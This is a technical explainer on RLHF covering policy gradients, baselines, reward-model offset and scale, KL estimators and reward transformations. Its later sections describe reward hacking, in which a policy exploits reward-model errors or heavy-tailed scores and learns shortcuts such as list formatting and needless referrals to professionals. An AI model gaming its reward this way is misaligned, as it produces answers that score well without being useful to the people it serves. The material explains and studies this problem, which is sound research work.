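# Reward signals and baselines in reinforcement learning from human feedback

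## How a reward trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model according to people's judgments of its answers. A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Drawing one token after another produces a response y. The probability of the whole response, written π_θ(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities. The subscript θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a probability distribution over possible actions, and in RLHF the policy is the language model.

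A model trained only to predict web text gives high probability to typical text, which is often a poor answer. RLHF assigns each response a single number, the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters θ so that high-reward responses become more probable.

### The steps of RLHF

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied an early version of the procedure to summarising articles and continuing stories in a given style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the procedure to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows general instructions.

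Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then used supervised training to teach GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine sampled responses to each of 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The final stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, without human labels. The policy produced responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

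People compare responses in this procedure because they are bad at scoring them individually. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that labelers struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked to give a response an absolute score. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn comparisons into scores. It assumes that the difference between two responses' scores determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

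Ouyang and colleagues describe the reinforcement-learning stage as a bandit problem. The policy responds to a prompt, the reward model gives the response a number, and the episode ends. Much RLHF software instead treats each token as a separate action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* for treating the whole response as a single action, because the reward model scores only finished responses. The choice makes little difference to the mathematics, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

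### The objective and its ideal solution

RLHF does not maximise the reward alone. The standard objective is

J(θ) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses from the current policy, and r(x,y) is the reward. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, usually the supervised model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves probability onto responses that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away.

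One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In the story-continuation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged only style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

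Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, the penalty can go inside the reward. Maximising J is the same as maximising the average of

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

This form also leads to an exact answer to the question of which policy would be best if the network could represent any distribution. Define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

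where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result into R gives, for each prompt,

J = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π_θ = π_opt. The ideal policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

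Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, A keeps its weight of 0.8 while B's becomes 0.2·e² ≈ 1.48. After rescaling, B has probability 0.65. With β = 1 it would have 0.40, and with β = 0.1 more than 0.999. The ideal policy at β = 0.5 still gives the worse answer about a third of the time because the penalty for always answering B is too large. Always answering B gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5·log 5 ≈ 0.80, a net of 0.20. The unchanged reference model also nets 0.20, while the ideal policy nets 0.41.

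Raising both rewards by 10 multiplies both weights by exp(10/β). This factor cancels in the rescaling, so the ideal policy doesn't change. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions have the same ideal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Rewards therefore affect the ideal policy only through their differences between responses to the same prompt.

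With a real language model, nobody can compute π_opt directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to avoid reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rewrites the reward in terms of the policy. Z(x) then cancels, and the policy can train directly on the human comparisons. DPO needs these comparisons, while policy-gradient methods accept any reward function, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad survey of the field, cites as an advantage over DPO.

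### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning approaches the ideal policy by small steps in θ, each along the gradient of J, the direction in which J rises fastest. Leave the penalty aside for a moment and fix one prompt. The expected reward is a sum over responses, and its gradient is

∇J = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) · r(x,y)

The sum has far too many terms to compute, and sampling cannot estimate it in this form, because ∇π_θ is not a probability distribution. The log-derivative trick repairs this. By the chain rule, ∇log π_θ = ∇π_θ / π_θ, and therefore ∇π_θ = π_θ · ∇log π_θ. Substituting gives

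∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · r(x,y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) = E[r(x,y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

The policy's probabilities now weight the sum, so an average over sampled responses estimates it. The vector ∇log π_θ(y|x) is the score function (unrelated to a reward model's score), and it points in the direction in parameter space that makes response y more probable. Each update samples some responses, multiplies each one's score function by its reward, and moves the parameters along the average. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this family of methods under the name REINFORCE. In the simplest form, each response receives one reward at the end, which is the weight on every token.

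The derivation does not require differentiating r, so the reward can come from a neural network, a person or a computer program, as long as it is a number.

Restoring the KL penalty means replacing r with R. Because R contains log π_θ, it changes with θ, which adds a term to the gradient equal to −β times the average of the score function. That average is zero because the probabilities of all responses sum to one for every θ. Training code can therefore compute R for each sampled response and treat it as a constant.

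### Why the estimate is noisy

REINFORCE gives the right gradient on average, but the estimate from any one batch can be far off. Suppose the model in the two-response example has a single parameter θ, the probability of B is 1/(1+e^(−θ)), currently 0.2, and there is no penalty. The score function is then 0.8 for B and −0.2 for A, and the true gradient is 0.2 · 0.8 · 1 = 0.16. A single sample is B with probability 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.8. Otherwise it is A, and the estimate is 0 because A's reward is 0. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.32, twice the true gradient.

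Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change which response is better, but it makes the gradient estimate much noisier. A sample of B now gives 11 · 0.8 = 8.8 and a sample of A gives 10 · (−0.2) = −2. The average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation has grown to 4.32, which is 27 times the gradient. Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient now takes an average over 729 samples, compared with four for the original rewards.

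Gradient variance measures this spread as the expected squared distance between the estimated gradient and the true one, over random draws of responses. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says it comes from small batches of randomly sampled text and is worse when rewards are only 0 or 1 than when they are closely clustered. There is some dispute about how much it hurts in practice. Ahmadian and colleagues accept that earlier studies saw REINFORCE fail on language tasks, but attribute this to policies that started from random or weak parameters. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so wildly different gradients are less likely.

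One remedy for the problem in the shifted example is to subtract a number, called the baseline, from the reward before multiplying. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on which response the policy sampled. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. If the baseline is the policy's expected reward for the prompt, a positive advantage means the response scored better than the policy's average for that prompt. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Some algorithms also divide the advantage by a measure of spread and call the result the advantage too.

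### What PPO adds

Generating text is slow, and REINFORCE uses each batch for only one step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, takes several steps on the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed it for simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

After the first step, the policy differs from the one that produced the batch, π_old. PPO corrects for this by weighting each action with the ratio ρ = π_θ/π_old, which starts at 1. Left unchecked, repeated steps can drive the ratio far from 1 and wreck the policy, so PPO maximises, with advantage A,

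min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where clip holds ρ within the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage and its ratio has already passed 1.2, the expression is flat and the gradient vanishes. For a negative advantage the same happens below 0.8. An action whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still receives its full correction, thanks to the minimum.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that an untrained random policy got 0 and the best result was 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, though the second average is negative only because of a very low score on one task. Language models seem much less prone to such failures. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained language models with RLHF, the clip was active less than 5% of the time, and removing it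 made no meaningful difference to learning.

PPO also comes with a critic, a second trained network that predicts the reward to come from the prompt and the tokens so far. The prediction serves as a baseline, and it can differ from token to token. It is expensive, because the critic is usually a large language model in its own right. A PPO run may hold four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. (π_old is not a fifth. It is the policy as it stood when it generated the current batch, whereas the reference model stays frozen throughout.)

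### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks a program can replace the reward model. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the tests for a piece of code, and returns 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A learned reward model is still needed for qualities that nobody can write a program to check, such as whether advice is tactful or an essay engaging. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) calls RLVR the standard paradigm for post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, but this is too strong as a description of all post-training.

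When a program can check the answer, using that check as the reward has practical advantages. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, the program returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run, and requires no second model. A learned reward model is an approximation, and training tends to exploit its errors. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as not directly manipulable by the policy, but this holds only if the check is sound, and code can pass a thin set of tests and still be wrong. A fixed reward that takes little compute is close to ideal for comparing two baselines, because a difference in results cannot come from differences between reward models. Much of the 2025 and 2026 evidence on baselines therefore comes from maths and coding runs.

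The gradient derivation above also holds for RLVR, since it only requires r to be a number. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the RLVR objective in the same form, including the KL penalty, with r restricted to 0 or 1. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), the main policy-gradient algorithms in RLVR differ mostly in how they define the advantage.

The settings in which that algebra is used differ. Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* that RLVR runs often shrink or drop the KL penalty, because a correct check leaves less for the policy to exploit. The rewards are also distributed differently. With a 0/1 reward, the average for a prompt is the policy's success rate p, and the variance is p(1−p). Scores from a reward model have no natural zero or unit. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance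 1 on the starting model's responses. Neither adjustment centres the scores for each prompt separately, so an easy prompt can still have high rewards for nearly every response, much like the example with 10 added to both.

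## Turning human comparisons into a score

To turn comparisons into scores, the Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. In the other direction, the score difference is the log odds of the preference, log[P/(1−P)]. OpenAI's summarisation project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), used this log-odds output directly as the reward, without converting it back into a probability.

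### Training the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. The original layer turned the network's internal representation of the text, a vector h, into a probability for every possible next token. The new layer, called a linear head, computes a single number, w·h + b, and training adjusts the vector w along with the rest of the network. Ziegler and colleagues initialized the head with random weights but kept the pretrained network, because scoring text depends on the language ability learned in pretraining.

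The reward model takes the prompt and response as one continuous text. The head produces a number at every token, but only the number at the end of the response is used as the score, because h reflects the whole response only at that point. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 code, found that the original code discards the other numbers. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the numbers at earlier tokens are meaningless in a standard reward model. That paper adds loss terms that train each of them to predict the final score.

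For each comparison the network scores the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. The loss, which training tries to lower, is

loss = −log σ(d), with d = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Then d = 0.8, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the labeler had chosen the other response, d would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 1, which is −0.31 in the first case and −0.69 in the second. Gradient descent therefore increases d in both cases, but the derivative is more than twice as large in magnitude when the model has the order wrong.

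The size of the step also depends on the distance between the two responses' representations. The gradient for the head is (σ(d) − 1)·(h_w − h_l), so two responses with similar representations produce a small update even if the model ranks them badly. This is a problem for code, where a correct answer and a broken one may differ by a single character. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and found that its reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the weakest gradients. Weighting each pair by the inverse of the distance between its representations improved results on that category by more than 5%.

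Labelers often see more than two responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one contractor's ranking of nine answers gave Ouyang and colleagues 36 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four responses. Their loss is the negative logarithm of a fraction, e^r for the chosen response over the sum of e^r for all four. With only two responses, it reduces to the pairwise loss.

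### The undetermined offset

Scores of 6.2 and 5.4 would have given the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, because only the difference enters. The constant b in the linear head cancels for the same reason, and its gradient is always zero. The shift can even be different for every prompt. Take any function C(x) of the prompt and define r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x). Then

r′(x,y_w) − r′(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) + C(x) − r(x,y_l) − C(x) = d

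and every comparison in the dataset has exactly the loss it had before. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, a difference between two scores for the same prompt has a meaning as log odds, but a single score does not.

*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions for a unique set of Bradley–Terry scores. A constraint must fix their overall level, such as requiring them to sum to zero, and a chain of comparisons must link every item to every other. Chess ratings come close to meeting the second condition, since two players who have never met usually have opponents in common. Preference data for language models don't meet it, because no labeler compares a sonnet written for one prompt with a bug fix written for another. The scores for each prompt therefore have their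 own free constant.

A neural network complicates this slightly because it scores features of the text and shares its parameters across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores can still be meaningfully compared only between items or features linked by similar training comparisons. If the sonnet scores 6 and the bug fix scores 2, that is not evidence that the sonnet is the better answer. The network has to output some score, so it has some C(x), but this comes from the initial weights and the side effects of updates meant to fit score differences.

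C(x) has no effect on the ideal policy, but it adds noise to the sampled gradient, like the 10 added to both rewards in the two-response example. It also matters when someone treats a score as an absolute number. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to story continuations that had no full stop between the 16th and 24th token. If ordinary scores had averaged −5, this intended penalty would have encouraged such continuations. Capping the score, or applying any other nonlinear transformation, also gives results that depend on C(x).

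### The scale and its exchange with β

Doubling all the scores, unlike adding a constant to them, changes the loss. If 73% of labelers prefer one response to another, the loss for that pair is lowest when the preferred response scores 1 point higher (d = 1), so in principle the data determine the scale of the scores.

In practice, most pairs get only one judgment. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to several labelers. When each pair has a single label and the network is flexible enough to rank every training pair correctly, training can always lower the loss by scaling up the scores. In the example above, a score difference of d = 0.8 gives a loss of 0.37. Doubling the difference lowers the loss to 0.18, and doubling it again lowers it to 0.04. No finite scale minimizes the loss, so the scale of the scores depends on when training stops.

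In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), reward models ranked over 99.3% of the training pairs correctly after five passes through the data, with an average loss below 0.04 on general chat and below 0.005 on maths. A loss of 0.04 on a pair means the model gives the preferred response a 96% probability of being chosen. People are much less consistent on open-ended tasks. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Much of the models' confidence probably comes from memorising the training pairs. Ziegler and colleagues stopped after one pass to avoid this, and Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting after a single pass.

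Even a well-fitted reward scale combines how much better one answer is with how consistently people choose it. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) writes the model with an explicit choice temperature τ, which is high when people choose erratically. The predicted choices depend only on the ratio of the reward to τ, so multiplying both by the same number doesn't change them. For the same two answers, the fitted difference is 2.2 if careful labelers pick the better one 90% of the time, but 0.41 if hurried labelers pick it 60% of the time.

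The scale matters in reinforcement learning because β is a price in units of reward. Multiplying the reward by k turns the objective into

E[k·r] − β·KL = k · (E[r] − (β/k)·KL)

The factor k in front does not move the maximum, so multiplying the reward by k gives the same optimal policy as dividing β by k. In the two-response example, with rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the ideal policy gave the better answer 65% of the time. Doubling the rewards to 0 and 2 raises this to 93%, as does halving β to 0.25 instead. A published value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward.

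One way around this is to choose a target KL divergence from the reference model and adjust β to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments, after finding that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. Their controller raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when it is below, by at most 2% per update. With this controller, the scale of the reward hardly matters in the long run, since doubling the reward roughly doubles β.

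### How practitioners fix offset and scale

Hugging Face describes the arithmetic Ziegler and colleagues used to set both the zero point and the scale of the rewards. Their code measures the mean μ and standard deviation s of the scores on the reference model's responses, then replaces each score r with (r − μ)/s. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, a raw score of 5 becomes 1. The code does this before training the reward model and again afterwards. On the resulting scale, the reward of −1 for a missing full stop is one standard deviation below the reference model's average. InstructGPT's adjustment only shifted the scores, so it left their scale as training had set it.

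Rafailov and colleagues later described earlier work as normalising the reward to mean 0 for every prompt, to lower its variance. This overstates what these two projects did, since each used one constant for the whole dataset.

A more recent technique adds a penalty λ·(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))² to the loss for each prompt during reward-model training. For scores of 6.2 and 5.4 and λ = 0.01, the penalty is 1.35, well above the ranking loss of 0.37. Shifting the scores to 0.4 and −0.4 removes the penalty without changing the ranking loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes centring as an option in TRL, an open-source training library. Not all reward models use it. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tested values of λ up to 0.1 and left the term out of its default recipe.

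Centring does not make scores comparable as measures of quality, because the penalty puts zero at the midpoint of whichever two responses the dataset paired. Two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another all end up with scores around zero.

Normalisation over the training prompts is still in use. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether certain reward models were harder for a policy to exploit than others. Before each RLHF run, they estimated the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the initial policy's responses to all the training prompts, then used these to normalise rewards during training. They compared runs at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02. Without a common scale, the same β would have been a weak penalty for one reward model and a strong one for another. Their algorithm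 also subtracted the average reward of the four responses to each prompt, which removes C(x) exactly.

Some pipelines ask a language model whether a response is good and use the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward, with no trained head. In principle, judging one response at a time avoids the problem of C(x). Wang and colleagues note that a reward model trained on good-or-bad labels for individual responses learns the log odds that a response is good. A score of zero then means even odds. A "Yes" probability is comparable across prompts to the extent that the judge is equally strict on all of them. It also compresses differences near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 give almost the same reward, but their log odds differ by 2.3.

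### The reward for each token

Training code that treats every token as an action needs a reward for every token. The KL penalty splits up naturally, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. Token t receives

−β · [log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the usual arrangement.

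Hugging Face works through a case with the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would". The reward model's score is 0.4, and the policy has moved slightly away from the reference model. With β = 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's code for the story tasks, the rewards are:

| Token | log π_ref | log π_θ | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.321 | −3.653 | −0.332 | 0.050 |
| he | −4.998 | −5.041 | −0.043 | 0.006 |
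| would | −3.869 | −3.234 | 0.635 | −0.095 + 0.4 = 0.305 |

(Hugging Face's text adds β times the difference, without the minus sign in Ziegler and colleagues' formula. Taken literally, that would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.) The comma gets a small bonus because the policy now gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. Whole responses can also get a bonus, but the average penalty over the policy's responses is never negative.

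The three rewards add up to 0.361, which is R(x,y) in the KL-penalised objective for this response. *Advantage Matching* (2026) calls this sum the KL-regularised return. Splitting it into per-token rewards helps reduce noise in the gradient estimate. The choice of "would" cannot affect the log ratio of the comma before it, so the code can multiply each token's score function by only the rewards from that token onward. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this drops almost half of the terms in the KL gradient without changing its average.

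### The KL term in the reward or in the loss

In the arrangement above, the code computes the log ratio, holds it fixed as part of the reward, and multiplies it by the score function. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic, popularised adding an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiating that estimate instead. The two methods generally give different gradients.

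The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so a change in θ alters both the log ratio of each response and how often the policy produces it. Differentiating an estimate of the divergence captures only the first effect, because the software cannot differentiate through random sampling.

The derivative of the plain log ratio, log(π_θ/π_ref), known as K1, is the score function, which averages to zero. Putting K1 in the loss therefore does not pull the policy towards the reference model and only adds noise. Tang and Munos ran a small simulation that was supposed to bring a policy closer to a target, but the divergence rose.

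GRPO uses an estimate called K3. With q = π_ref/π_θ, it is q − 1 − log q. Its average is also the KL divergence, it is never negative, and it usually fluctuates less than K1. But Tang and Munos show that differentiating K3 gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), with the two models swapped. The optimum under this swapped penalty is

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, this hardly matters: both penalties lead to the better answer about 65% of the time. With β = 0.1, the intended optimum gives the better answer more than 99.9% of the time and the swapped one only 92%. The swapped penalty becomes very large when the policy abandons a response that the reference model often gives.

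Long responses introduce another error. When the code differentiates a penalty computed separately at each token, the gradient omits each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient at best.

Using K3 in the reward causes a different problem. Compared with K1, it adds a term that pushes the policy to increase the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. This swapped divergence almost equals the original one near the reference model, where the policy starts, so the added term cancels most of the penalty there.

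*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tests all four combinations by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on maths problems with rewards from an automatic checker.

| KL term | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, best results |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Correct gradient minus the swapped one | Partial or complete collapse |
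| K3 in the loss | Swapped, token by token | Stable, weaker results |

The gap between the two stable options varied by model and subject. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative 6% on maths tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lead was 16% on maths and 4% on the science questions. K1 in the reward also did better when the responses came from an outdated copy of the policy, as is common in large runs, although none of the four gradients is exactly right in that setting.

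The penalty can work in the loss. Tang and Munos show that half the squared log ratio, ½·[log(π_θ/π_ref)]², has the correct KL gradient when the code differentiates it for a whole response, even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence. Shah and colleagues note that K3 gives the correct gradient, up to a constant factor, if the code puts it in both the reward and the loss. The gradient needs checking because an estimate can have the right average and still produce the wrong update.

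These experiments are good evidence for using K1 in the reward, but the penalty had little to protect against with a maths checker. In Shah and colleagues' runs, smaller values of β gave better performance. Neither study measured how much the choice of estimator matters with a learned reward model.

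## Capping and reshaping the score

Standard RLHF puts the reward model's score into its objective unchanged, although the human comparisons don't justify this choice. Any increasing function of the score ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order, but a nonlinear one changes which policy is optimal. The choice of function determines how much more an excellent answer is worth than a good one.

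### Log odds as a measure of value

The difference between two responses' raw scores is the log odds that the first beats the second. Raising a response's chance of beating some alternative from 50% to 73% therefore adds 1 to its score, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object that training then rewards both improvements equally, though few readers would notice the second.

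Wang and colleagues work out the effect on the ideal policy, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β). Suppose one response beats a reference response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, using the raw score as the reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by exp(6.91 − 4.60) ≈ 10. Using the log-probability of winning multiplies them by only 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.01. Lowering β to 0.1 raises both factors to the power 1/β = 10, giving about 11 billion and 1.09. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can tell two such responses apart. If it can't, the large shift under the raw score is a response to noise.

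If one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model can only fit the data with an infinite score difference, and the ideal policy then never gives the losing response, whatever the value of β. This can happen by chance. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that reward models usually underfit such data, which keeps the scores finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. The 2025 paper *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* similarly traces DPO's over-optimisation to an implicit reward that has no upper limit and can dominate the KL term.

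### Reward hacking and extreme scores

The KL penalty is supposed to limit reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward by exploiting its flaws, without improving the answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty can do this depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how fast the probability of a reward above t falls as t grows. In a light tail this probability falls at least exponentially, and in a heavy tail it falls more slowly than any exponential.

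Suppose a policy copies the reference model except that, with a small probability α, it gives a response with a reward above t. If the reference model gives such responses with probability q, the KL divergence is roughly α·log(α/q). Setting α = 10/t adds about 10 or more to the average reward. With the heavy tail q = 1/t², the divergence is about 0.09 at t = 1,000 and about 0.001 at t = 100,000. With the light tail q = e^(−t), it is about 10 at t = 1,000. Under a heavy tail, then, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence. If the high rewards come from errors in the reward model, the policy's answers are no more useful on average than the reference model's.

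A bounded reward prevents this because no response can score high enough to make up for its rarity. The bound has to apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues warn that a sigmoid of the *average* reward fails, since rare extreme responses can still raise the average.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Their extreme case is therefore probably not the cause of most reward hacking today. But light tails guarantee good results only if the reward model's errors are independent of how useful the response is, and they accept that this seems false in practice.

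Limits on extreme rewards also appear in training for step-by-step reasoning, where a model may score each step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes two such limits. Clip caps the reward for a step, and Delta limits the change in reward from one step to the next. Both are meant to stop the policy from getting more reward by repeating itself or writing longer solutions.

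### The log-sigmoid-centred transformation

Wang and colleagues derive a transformation from an explicit goal, which is to sample from the reference model's responses but keep only the "good" ones. Let G = 1 mean that a response is good. By Bayes' rule,

π(y | x, G=1) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(G=1 | x,y)

Raising the last factor to the power 1/β gives control over how strongly training favours good responses. The ideal policy for a reward u has the form π_ref(y|x)·exp(u(x,y)/β), and the two expressions match when

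u(x,y) = log P(G=1 | x,y)

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of this is σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score, so

u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x))

The slope of the log-sigmoid-centred transformation with respect to the raw score is one minus the probability of beating the reference. The slope is nearly 1 far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and 0.01 for a response with a 99% probability of beating it. The transformed reward has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit.

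Because the transformation is nonlinear, the prompt's arbitrary offset C(x) no longer cancels unless r_ref(x) contains it too. Suppose two responses score 0 and 1, and the code uses a fixed reference of 0 for every prompt. The transformed rewards differ by 0.38. If this prompt's offset were 5 points higher, they would differ by 0.004, and if it were 5 points lower, by 0.99. The same human preference would therefore have almost no effect on one prompt and almost its full effect on another. Subtracting a score for the same prompt removes the offset before the sigmoid is applied.

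For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the supervised model and estimated the 85th percentile of their scores. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at several values of β. At every level of KL divergence, two judges, a larger PaLM 2 model and a larger reward model, preferred the policies trained on the transformed reward.

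The transformed runs produced fewer very high and fewer very low scores than raw-score runs with a similar KL divergence. They also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

Neither half of the transformation improved the results alone. Centring alone leaves the ideal policy unchanged, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than the raw score.

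### Combining several reward models

Developers often want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and train a reward model for each quality. They usually combine the raw scores in a weighted sum, so a very high score on one quality can make up for a poor score on the other.

Wang and colleagues compare two responses. One beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, while the other beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Their summed log odds are equal, at 4.39, so the raw sum favours neither. Summing the log-probabilities instead gives log(0.9·0.9) = log 0.81 for the balanced response and log(0.45·0.99) ≈ log 0.45 for the other. With this sum as the reward and β = 1, the policy multiplies the odds in favour of the balanced response by about 1.8.

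The sum works as a logical AND because adding the logarithms of two probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good on both counts. This does not require helpful answers to be harmless in general.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the transformed sum produced more responses that beat the supervised model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They credit this mainly to the AND effect, because the advantage appeared even at low KL divergence, where there is little reward hacking. Reference values replace weights in balancing the two rewards. For example, a lower reference for harmlessness flattens that reward sooner and leaves more of the training signal to helpfulness.

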